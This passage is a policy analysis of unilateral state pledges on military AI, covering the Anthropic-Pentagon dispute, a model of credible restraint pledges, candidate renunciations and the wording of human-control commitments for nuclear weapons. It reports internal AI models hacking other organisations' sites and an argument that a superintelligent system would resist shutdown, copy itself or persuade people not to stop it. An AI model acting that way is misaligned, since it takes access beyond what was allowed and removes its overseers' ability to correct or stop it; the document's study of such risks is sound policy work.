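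The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The Pentagon accepted written limits from another supplier, OpenAI, which announced an agreement within hours and published part of it. Under the agreement, the department may not use OpenAI's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at the time. But the clause forbids only what the department's rules already forbade, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

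The government was willing to say what it did not want and to commit in writing to obeying its existing rules, but it refused a separate prohibition that would apply regardless of what those rules allowed. It had a respectable reason, since a general may not want a supplier's lawyers interpreting a contract during a war. A government that refuses such a clause to a company could still make the same promise to other states, where it would keep control of how the promise is interpreted.

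A foreign analyst can still learn from the episode. Parnell described what the department wanted in February 2026, and the department could change its mind without breaking a promise. Michael's reference to China suggests that it was keeping its options open, at least on autonomous weapons, because it thought it might later need what it was disclaiming.

### A rule for choosing

The advantages and drawbacks of a pledge can go into one comparison. Let p be the chance that a rival believes the pledge and relaxes, and b the gain if it does. Let q be the chance that the state will later want the capability it has renounced, and v what the pledge would then cost it in delay and embarrassment. Finally, let a be the value of whatever deterrence the rival's uncertainty now provides. The state should declare restraint if

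p × b > q × v + a

Suppose that b is 3, as in the earlier example, and that the state has a one-in-five chance of persuading its rival. The expected gain from a pledge is then 0.6. Suppose also that v is 4 and that ambiguity deters nobody. If the state sees a 5 per cent chance of needing the capability, the expected loss is 0.2 and the pledge is worth making. If it sees a 25 per cent chance, the expected loss is 1.0 and staying ambiguous is better. Even at 5 per cent, staying ambiguous would be better if it had a small deterrent value of 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest chance of persuading a rival justifies a pledge only when the state is fairly sure it will not want the capability.

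| | Facts that favour silence | Facts that favour a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | The state may need it and cannot yet judge what it will do | The state has decided against it for its own reasons |
| | Nobody could see a breach, so a rival would gain little confidence | Outsiders could see a breach, or at least part of one |
| The rival | It becomes more cautious when it is unsure | It arms or automates when it is unsure |
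| | It would treat any promise as a trick or a sign of weakness | It has shown some willingness to adjust to what it learns |
| The alternatives | The state has no other reliable way to deter an attack | Its submarines or other forces already guarantee retaliation |
| | It can reassure the rival privately and keep the option | Private assurances have failed, or third states also need to hear the promise |

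When some facts favor declaring restraint and others favor ambiguity, the drafter should consider the capability first. A state that would break its pledge if circumstances changed slightly should stay silent, because a pledge would risk its credibility for a small gain. If the state is sure of its own restraint, it should decide based on how its rival is likely to react.

A state with missile submarines at sea has a strong case for promising not to automate nuclear launch. It gives up almost nothing, and without the promise its rivals might feel pressure to automate. North Korea has a weaker case, because fear of automatic retaliation may help to protect its leader. Autonomous weapons are a harder decision for every state, since most large armed forces expect to want them. A government that cannot say which ones it will never need should wait before promising anything about the whole class.

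## Choosing what to renounce beyond nuclear launch

A government that will not promise anything about autonomous weapons as a class may still be willing to rule out particular uses of AI. The most ambitious proposal concerns what a state would do if AI made it far stronger than every rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use such strength to threaten another country's survival. The paper is the fullest treatment so far of a restraint pledge on advanced AI, and it includes a formal model of when such a pledge would stop a rival from attacking.

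### The fear behind the proposal

Patell and Guest consider AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. If the United States had it well before anyone else, it might design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or manipulate foreign politics. Some analysts think this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that this is possible, since the United States would first have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to a bearable level. But rivals could fear such a lead, and act on that fear, even if it was mistaken. Patell and Guest use "trample" to mean using such a lead against a country's survival. A government that expected the United States to trample it might attack first and accept the risk of nuclear war.

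Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a preventive attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

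Under the proposed pledge, the United States could build any AI it liked, but would promise to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be the main beneficiary, because even a war it won would be extremely damaging. This is their reply to American critics who might call the pledge a concession to adversaries. They add that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War.

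The government would make the promise, although companies build the AI. This matters less than it might seem, because the government can buy what the companies make and rivals may not distinguish the companies from the government. After a program from Google's DeepMind reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

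### Two conditions for believing the promise

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state gains more from breaking its promise as it becomes more powerful. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can take it.

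Their appendix models this as a game. A leading state knows whether it wants to dominate its rival, but the rival doesn't. The leader makes a pledge, which it would lose *m* by breaking, and the rival decides whether to attack. If there is a war, each side loses *c* from the fighting (in the earlier test, *c* was the penalty for breaking a promise). If the rival holds back, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader that uses it gains *V*<sub>D</sub> minus *m*, and the rival loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than *c*.

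The pledge restrains even an aggressive leader if

*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*

This is the binding pledge from the earlier test, with discovery certain. In the basic version of the game, though, other states cannot tell from the pledge whether a leader is aggressive or restrained. A leader who stays silent gets attacked, so both kinds will make the pledge. Requiring a sacrifice up front does not help either, because an aggressive leader will accept any loss that a restrained leader would. The aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding war, since doing so keeps the chance of conquest later.

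The other condition concerns changes of intention. If *p* is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it acquires its advantage, the rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>

If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being at the leader's mercy, it attacks when it puts the chance of a change of heart above 10 per cent. A country that can change its president every four years would struggle to persuade anyone that the chance is so low. The condition matters only where the penalty is too small to restrain a later government. The rival would not need to care about that government's intentions if *m* exceeded the gain for every plausible future government.

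The model also assumes that the leader is certain to get its advantage. If the rival puts that chance at only *s*, the limit on *p* rises to *c* / (*s* × *V*<sub>B</sub>). With the same costs and *s* at 20 per cent, the rival holds back unless it thinks a change of heart is more likely than not. Patell and Guest likewise argue that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them, and that each doubt reduces how much reassurance they need. If rivals expect to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then.

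### What the United States could do to support it

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose apply to the AI itself. American developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. But training sometimes fails, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo it. A system that refuses to design a weapon might still do the research that leads to one, or help build a successor without that restriction. A rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems, which might mean letting outsiders track large amounts of computing power across the country.

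Other measures would limit who may use the systems, and how:

- The government could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.
- It could keep access to models without the sovereignty rule to a minimum, audit their use, and change the rule only through a public process.
- It could stop the defense secretary from waiving normal reports to Congress on the Pentagon's most secret programmes when they involve weapons derived from AI.
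- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and tighten the rules on reporting covert action.

The last of these needs careful drafting. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", but it defined the term as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no service members and end within hours. Several of the measures could also backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were nearly ready.

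Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be. The weakness of these measures is that most depend on the same government that the rival fears will change its mind. A president can replace officials and rewrite internal rules, and Biden's list of prohibited AI uses lasted less than 20 months. Laws are harder to undo, which makes the war-powers proposal the strongest of the measures, though Congress enacted none of the recent bills that Patell and Guest cite.

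Patell and Guest also sketch three more speculative devices, though they think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. It could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. It could build weapons that work only in defence. A missile that switches itself off on entering a rival's airspace needs only location data, whereas one that fires only after an enemy attack must detect whether an attack has happened, and either side might try to spoof it. Finally, the United States could arrange for its own first strike to disable important American assets automatically, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed UN sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. These devices would raise *m* far above the level set by reputational damage alone.

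### Restraint in the RAND and CSIS papers

Patell and Guest cite three shorter works, from CSIS and the American research organisation RAND, which use similar language for different policies. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" for a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more investment at home. The United States would worry about China's AI only if the gap became large enough to endanger American territory, and would loosen regulation so that its technology companies could grow. This policy would do little to reassure a rival that feared American AI, because the United States could follow it faithfully and still gain a decisive advantage.

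In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus on surviving the transition to AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI development or require rivals to believe what the United States says.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, comes closest to proposing a pledge. He suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to "preempt" each other's AI progress, and that the United States avoid giving the impression that it will use AI to subjugate others. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His strategy centres on resilience, with the promises as a base for further steps.

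### Can a promise bind a state that has won?

One objection is that a state with a decisive advantage has nobody left to punish it for breaking a pledge. Patell and Guest concede most of this. Other states enforce promises because they expect to deal with each other again, and a dominant state might not need them. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, particularly if it worked. Patell and Guest think a country that ruled by force would still lose the goodwill it could have had by growing rich peacefully, but they doubt that this would be enough to deter it.

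The objection is decisive if one state wins outright. Mazarr argues that this is unlikely, because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, and because factories and laboratories will need years to make use of it. A leader would then depend on other countries for a long time, and they could still punish it for breaking the pledge. But rivals would have less reason to attack. The pledge is most useful between these two cases, when a rival is unsure how large the lead will become and even modest reassurance might affect its decision whether to attack.

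Later evidence makes the gradual transition Mazarr described in February 2026 look less certain. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that a leading laboratory says AI has already begun to automate the development of its successors. Another difficulty, Rendall and colleagues argue, is that a government can promise only what it controls. If it loses control of a superintelligent system, its peaceful intentions will not protect anyone.

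### Five narrower candidates

The other candidates rule out more specific acts. Their proposers usually had an agreement between states in mind, but a state could adopt any of them alone.

**Attacks on nuclear command.** In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, urged the United States, Russia and China to agree to keep cyber intruders out of one another's nuclear command and warning systems. The idea has become more important because of AI, which Rendall and colleagues warn an adversary could use to threaten command and control. Sulmeyer writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that attackers have rarely achieved broad strategic effects, partly because they could not predict what their operations would do or assemble enough experts. AI agents could make up for some of the shortage of experts.

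A promise not to attack another state's nuclear command systems would be valuable even if no other state matched it, provided it was believed. A state that is more confident it could retaliate has less reason to fire early or to build a semi-automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Perimeter. But the promise would be hard to verify, because spying on a network leaves much the same traces as preparing to attack it, and many intrusions go unnoticed. Some satellites and networks also serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so the state making the promise would have to decide whether it covered those too.

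States could also renounce major strikes that AI starts by itself. After the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that superintelligence, the administration's term for AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but nobody has said how large a conventional strike or a cyberattack must be to count as major.

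CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, urged the United States and China to extend their talks from nuclear to conventional weapons. Stokes and Remler consider an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. The victim would see the damage but could not easily tell whether an officer had ordered it. They acknowledge the worry that a deal would constrain the United States more than China, whose record on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement was poor. That worry has less force here, since a state that keeps its own AI systems from starting a war by mistake is safer whatever its rival does. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model because each government had already decided on the restraint for itself, and the two negotiated only when and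 how to announce it.

**Sabotage of civilian data centres.** This candidate is a narrower version of Mazarr's promise not to preempt a rival's AI progress.

A state could renounce **systems that nobody can shut down**. The nearest official precedent is the proposal on deactivating systems in the American-led declaration on military AI. In a 2026 speech, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". The case for going further became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would resist being switched off, because shutdown would defeat almost any aim it had, and that it might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people not to shut it down. A state would therefore have to make this promise before it had such a system.

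Armed forces and companies would both find the promise awkward. A drone that keeps fighting after jamming has cut its radio link cannot receive an order to stop. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot be recalled once people have copied it. China has made such models central to its AI strategy. Limiting the promise to systems that the state or its contractors operate could avoid the problem with open-weight models, but it would leave out most of the copies.

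**Superintelligence.** The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about voluntary pauses. In its model, each side prefers leading to following, even when it expects racing to leave it worse off than not racing. A pause does not change those payoffs, so each side still wants to move first. Bessent put it more simply in September 2026, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The National Institute for Public Policy adds that China knows it is behind in several critical areas and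 would gain if everyone else slowed down. Rendall and colleagues agree that a race is dangerous but think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could slow down for a time at less risk than Bessent assumes, though it would be hard to know when China's intentions had changed.

The act is also hard to define. Fearon has asked how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. A workable pledge would have to use a measurable substitute, such as the computing power used to train a model, but better methods could make any fixed figure obsolete.

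### How the candidates compare

The table scores each pledge on five questions. The temptation to break a pledge counts against it but also in its favor, because a rival learns little from a promise that is easy to keep.

| The state promises not to | Is the act definable? | Would others see a breach? | Is there a temptation? | Can the state control the firms? | Does it help if others don't follow? |
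|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use powerful AI against another state's survival | Partly; conquest is clear, coercion less so | Yes, but perhaps too late | Very strong if the lead is real | Mostly; the state itself would carry out the act | Yes, if it makes rivals less likely to attack |
| Use AI to attack another state's nuclear command | Partly; some systems also serve conventional forces | Often not | Strong in a crisis | Mostly | Yes, if the rival believes it |
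| Let AI start major strikes by itself | Not yet; "major" has no agreed meaning | The strike, yes; who decided on it, rarely | Moderate, mainly for speed | Yes; the armed forces operate the systems | Yes; it prevents accidents |
| Sabotage civilian data centres | Yes for physical attacks; partly for cyber | Yes for physical attacks; often not for cyber | Weak now for physical attacks; strong for cyber | Mostly | A little |
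| Deploy AI that nobody can shut down | Yes for one installation; no for copies | Sometimes, after a failure | Moderate | Not for open models already released | Yes; it protects the state from its own systems |
| Build superintelligence before stated conditions are met | Poorly | Partly; data centres are visible, but not what they train | Very strong | Partly | Partly; a rival may build it anyway |

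The US government's control over AI companies has grown quickly. According to the Center for American Progress, the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks in 2026 and got OpenAI to agree to a limited release of another. These steps show that it can hold back a product, but not that it could stop a company from training a more capable model internally, which a promise about superintelligence would require. Perry World House sees an advantage in involving private firms because some of their testing methods and standards are already public. A pledge can refer to those more easily than to a secret military programme.

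None of the candidate pledges scores well on all five questions. The promise not to let AI start major strikes has the best prospects, because the state runs the systems and would benefit even if no other state made the same promise, but its terms need to be defined first. A state could also pledge to publish its research on keeping AI under control. The Center for American Progress argues that this might help the United States even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer.

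### Working through the data-centre pledge

The promise not to sabotage data centres shows how one candidate can pass in one form and fail in another.

A pledge not to sabotage civilian data centres would have to define "civilian". The Pentagon buys AI from commercial companies, so the same data centre may serve both hospitals and the military, and a state that wanted to attack it could call it a military target. The drafter could instead cover every data centre outside a military base while the two countries are not at war. "Sabotage" is harder to define. Destroying a building or its power supply plainly counts. But an intruder could also corrupt a training run so that the resulting model performs slightly worse, and the same access would let a spy copy the model without damaging anything. A pledge against all intrusion would ban espionage, which no major power is likely to give up. A pledge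 against damage alone would clearly rule out bombing a data centre, but it would be much less clear which cyber operations it ruled out.

A missile strike is also easier to detect than sabotage of a training run. Everyone would know about the strike within hours, and the missile's path would probably show who fired it. Engineers who found a fault caused by sabotage might blame their own code. When sabotage is this unlikely to be discovered, an unrestrained government that is strongly tempted will make the promise and break it.

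Covert interference is a real temptation for states. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a one-off game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Later versions of the model add repeated play, which can make cooperation easier to sustain if each side can see what the other did last time, but this is often impossible when sabotage is hidden.

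Physical attacks tempt governments much less. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of targets without using nuclear weapons, and that neither could tell when the other's progress had become dangerous enough to justify a war. As with no first use, a pledge not to attack would also add little to the penalty for attacking. By that reasoning, the pledge is believable, but other states would learn almost nothing from it.

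A promise never to attack data centres means more because some Americans have openly proposed such attacks. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a doctrine Mazarr criticises, each power would deter the other from seeking dominance by threatening to disable its AI projects through covert operations or physical damage. As with automated launch, only a government that relies on the threat loses leverage by renouncing it, so the promise is evidence that a government does not rely on it, but not evidence that it has no plans for secret interference.

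Firms matter less for this pledge than for most of the other candidates, because few companies have a reason to attack a foreign competitor's buildings. But the incidents of July 2026 showed that a company's AI can break into someone else's systems without being told to. A state could promise to investigate and stop such attacks from its territory, since it cannot honestly promise that they will never happen.

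If the rival does not reciprocate, the state still has to protect its own data centres, and Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing them. Hiding them would make several other pledges harder to believe, because a rival that does not know where the computers are cannot be sure that the state has no secret AI system or has not begun building superintelligence. The promise also conflicts with some plans for enforcing a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, keeps narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort against a state that builds superintelligence anyway. A government that wanted such a treaty would have to make an exception for those strikes, and the exception would cover the situation in which its rival most feared an attack.

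A broad promise not to interfere with a rival's AI progress is a poor choice because its most tempting breaches are hard to define and detect. A promise not to destroy data centres in peacetime would work, provided the state does not want to keep that threat available. The state would give up little and rule out one openly discussed plan of attack, but a rival would still have to guard its training runs.

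## Wording the pledge and finding what its qualifiers allow

Whether a pledge on data centres restrains anyone depends largely on how its drafter defines "sabotage". Promises of human control over nuclear weapons raise the same problem. They cover different stages of a decision and give the person different jobs, although commentators often treat them as a single "human in the loop" commitment.

AI could be used before a leader decides, during the decision, or when forces carry out the order, so a reader should first check which of these stages a pledge covers.

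### What each phrase adds or drops

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review makes the broadest pledge. It requires a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, which covers the stages before and after each decision. The main limit is the word "critical", because the Pentagon judges which actions qualify.

CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) quotes the review's sentence in full, beginning with "In all cases". That phrase was therefore not new in the Trump administration's 2026 version, although shorter quotations of the earlier text make it look new. The substantive change was the removal of "all actions critical to". Without those words, the promise could be read generously as covering every action, critical or not, or narrowly as requiring only one person somewhere in the process. The narrow reading fits the wording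 at least as well, so the 2026 text may be weaker than the one it replaced.

Both American versions cover the president's decisions to "initiate" and "terminate" nuclear use, but it is unclear whether they cover decisions made in between. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former Biden administration officials, Chris McGuire said that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He expected AI to make many decisions after the weapons were launched, possibly including some about further nuclear use. The text doesn't make clear whether every new strike counts as a new initiation, as a critic could argue.

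The 2024 Lima sentence covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and omits the stages before and after it. Pranay Vaddi, the other official in the interview, called it much simpler and less expansive than the American promise. The Chinese account may be narrower still. The 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* quotes it as calling for human control "instead of AI", whereas Su and colleagues quote it without those words. If the Chinese account does include them, Beijing could argue that the sentence doesn't cover automation that follows fixed rules.

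In section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, Congress focused on the execution of the president's nuclear decisions, stating that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying them out. Vaddi thinks this reaches further down the chain of command than the other texts, so that a regional commander with delegated authority would also have to act in person. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes more of the clause, which also protects "the validation of communications from command authorities", meaning the checks that an order is genuine. But AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's heading as "Sense of Congress", which normally marks an unenforceable opinion.

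China's 2025 white paper gives people "the ultimate responsibility", which is not the same as control. A general can be responsible for a launch that a machine started without his knowledge. The paper also says that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, but Beijing decides which systems are relevant.

Russia's 2026 report gives human judgment a "decisive role", but translations differ on the role of the highest leadership. The Arms Control Association quotes a version with "strict oversight", while Strategic Simplicity's newsletter, *Messages from Moscow*, has "strict control". The difference probably comes from the Russian word *kontrol*, which can mean either. The newsletter also quotes the preceding sentence, which states that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Unlike China, Russia therefore names the person who decides.

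The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons, as does the sentence in China's white paper. According to AsiaOne, Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the understanding in several ways in one interview. In one version AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions", and in another nobody should launch a major operation "without a human being involved". Involvement is the weakest human role in these texts, because a person who only watches a screen is involved.

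### Five systems against seven texts

Testing the texts on particular machines shows these differences more clearly. The five systems here are imaginary.

1. A **classifier** labels each object that the warning sensors detect as a missile or a false alarm. Officers see the label but not the data behind it.
2. A **ranking tool** puts strike options in order for the president, who picks one.
3. A **target planner** redirects nuclear weapons to new targets after the president has approved a strike, and no officer approves the changes.
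4. A **relay**, which leaders switch on in a crisis, sends launch orders by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and cannot reach them.
5. An **automatic recall** orders bombers home if it concludes that the warning behind the strike was false.

The classifier is close to existing technology. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

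In the grid, "barred" means a state could not field the system without plainly breaking its pledge, and "disputed" means it could defend fielding the system with a reasonable argument.

| Text | Classifier | Ranking tool | Target planner | Relay | Automatic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All actions critical to informing and executing" (US, 2022) | Disputed | Disputed | Barred | Barred | Disputed |
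| "The decision to use" (Lima, 2024) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed |
| "Positive human actions in execution" (US Congress) | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Barred | Disputed |
| "In all cases", for "informing and executing" (US, 2026) | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Barred | Disputed |
| "Ultimate responsibility" (China, 2025) | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
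| "Decisive role" (Russia, 2026) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Disputed |
| "Major military actions" (Shenzhen, 2026) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed |

Only four of the 35 cells are clear prohibitions, and three of those concern the relay.

The argument over the classifier and the ranking tool depends on the meaning of "informing". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says that a leader would still technically be in the loop if software did everything from reading the sensors to recommending a strike. The article also says it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warnings.

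McGuire, who proposed a promise of this kind inside the White House in 2021, supports the narrow reading. He calls it "profoundly wrong" to understand the aim as keeping AI out of nuclear command, since he expects AI to improve early warning. Encode, a group that helped Congress with section 1638, reads that section the same way in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. But rivals have only the wording of the 2022 review to go on, and the wider reading fits that wording better, because a warning of attack is surely critical to informing a president.

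The 2022 text bars the AI target planner because choosing what a nuclear weapon will hit is critical to executing the order. The 2026 text omits the phrase "all actions critical to", so it is less clear whether the planner is barred. Vaddi imagines a future in which the president approves "option 1A" and autonomous systems then find and hit the targets by themselves. He asks whether a human decision would have to cover each system. No American nuclear delivery system works like this today, so the government has not needed to answer the question.

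A leader who switches on the relay has arguably made the decision in advance, since "the decision to use" does not specify when he must make it, although most people assume these promises forbid such a machine. Russia could make the same argument about its president. China wants human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", but its leaders would have authorised the relay. The American texts close this gap by requiring a person at the stage of execution. The General Assembly's resolution 80/23 of 2025 comes fairly close to closing it. According to Kimball, the resolution urges states to affirm that command systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, though this would not cover a relay that uses fixed rules instead of AI.

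An automatic recall of bombers might prevent a war, but the American promises may rule it out because they cover decisions to terminate nuclear use. An enemy who could fool the recall system could also disarm the bombers, which is a military reason to rule it out. A drafter who wants to allow such a device should say so explicitly in the pledge.

Some dangerous systems fall outside the grid. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers an AI with authority to attack satellites using conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. A promise limited to nuclear weapons would not cover this system. China's white paper might cover it if Beijing counted it as a relevant weapons system, and the Shenzhen formula might cover it if the two governments agreed that an attack on a satellite is a major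 military action.

### When the person in the loop decides nothing

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. Officers would spend part of that time confirming the warning, which might leave the president only a few minutes to decide. Nobody can audit a machine's reasoning in that time, so the president would have little basis for accepting or rejecting its conclusion.

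Automation bias is psychologists' term for undue deference to a computer's advice. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Those without an automated aid responded to 97 per cent of the important events, while those with an aid responded to only 59 per cent of the events that it failed to flag, although their gauges were accurate.

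More recent experiments came closer to a decision to kill. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one from memory. A robot then gave a random answer. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their answer well over half the time, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

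Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a more complicated pattern the same year when they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training may therefore help, but a short course could make officers trust the machine too much.

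None of these participants was a warning officer facing a possible nuclear war, and real officers have sometimes doubted their warning systems. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov discounted a satellite system's report of an American attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he was sceptical because he knew the system was new and untested. An officer whose system had been reliable for ten years would have less reason to doubt it.

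The false alarm of November 1979 points to another limit, which is that a person needs a source of information independent of the machine. Someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then displayed a large Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI fed the same data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, and that only somebody able to look beyond the data could have recognised the mistake. This slightly overstates the case, because American officers dismissed the alarm partly by checking the satellites and radars directly, which software could also do.

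The United States used AI to help identify targets in its 2026 war against Iran. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about unverified assessments. But nobody can count the strike as a case of automation bias without knowing what the software recommended and who checked it.

Saltini and Pan (2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*) conclude that states should promise a result instead of a procedure. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year, and borrow their method from nuclear power regulation. In that field, a 1986 US benchmark set the frequency of a large radioactive release at less than 1 in a million per reactor per year. Analysts draw a tree of everything that could follow an initial fault and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails.

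As an invented example, suppose that a classifier reports a false attack once in 20 years, and that backup systems and officers each miss the error once in 1,000 times. The yearly risk of a false warning reaching the leadership is then 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 20 million, which is within the limit even if every such warning led to a launch. If the officers instead defer to the machine two times in three, as Holbrook's participants did, there is still a human in the loop, but the risk rises to about 1 in 30,000, more than 300 times the limit.

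The proposal is better as an internal engineering rule than as a public pledge, because no state could confirm a risk that small from experience and no rival could check the calculation. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that confident estimates may be impossible.

### The words for autonomous weapons

China listed the features of a lethal autonomous weapon in a paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018, and later used much the same list to define the "unacceptable" weapons that states should ban:

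- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination once the device has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

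On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five features to count. A weapon with an off switch would therefore fall outside the definition, however it chose its targets. The requirement of indiscriminate effect means the pledge adds even less, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Three imaginary systems help to compare this list with the phrases that other governments use. The first, the radar hunter, is the drone from the earlier example. It attacks radars on a stretch of coast for an hour, and its officer can call it back. The second is the same drone after jamming has cut its link. The third is a swarm that adds new types of target as it learns, but its operator can still stop it.

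| Wording | Radar hunter | Same drone, link cut | Swarm that adds targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's five features | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Fully autonomous" (Britain and France) | Allowed | Disputed | Disputed |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US) | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |
| "Meaningful human control" (many states that want a treaty) | Disputed | Disputed | Barred |

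"Fully autonomous" does not specify when a human must be in control. The drone is no longer under human control once its link fails, but an officer set its limits beforehand. The American phrase concerns the officer's judgment before the launch, so losing the link matters less as long as the drone stays within its set time and area. The swarm is disputed because Pentagon rules require new tests when learning changes how a weapon operates, but do not make clear how much change requires them.

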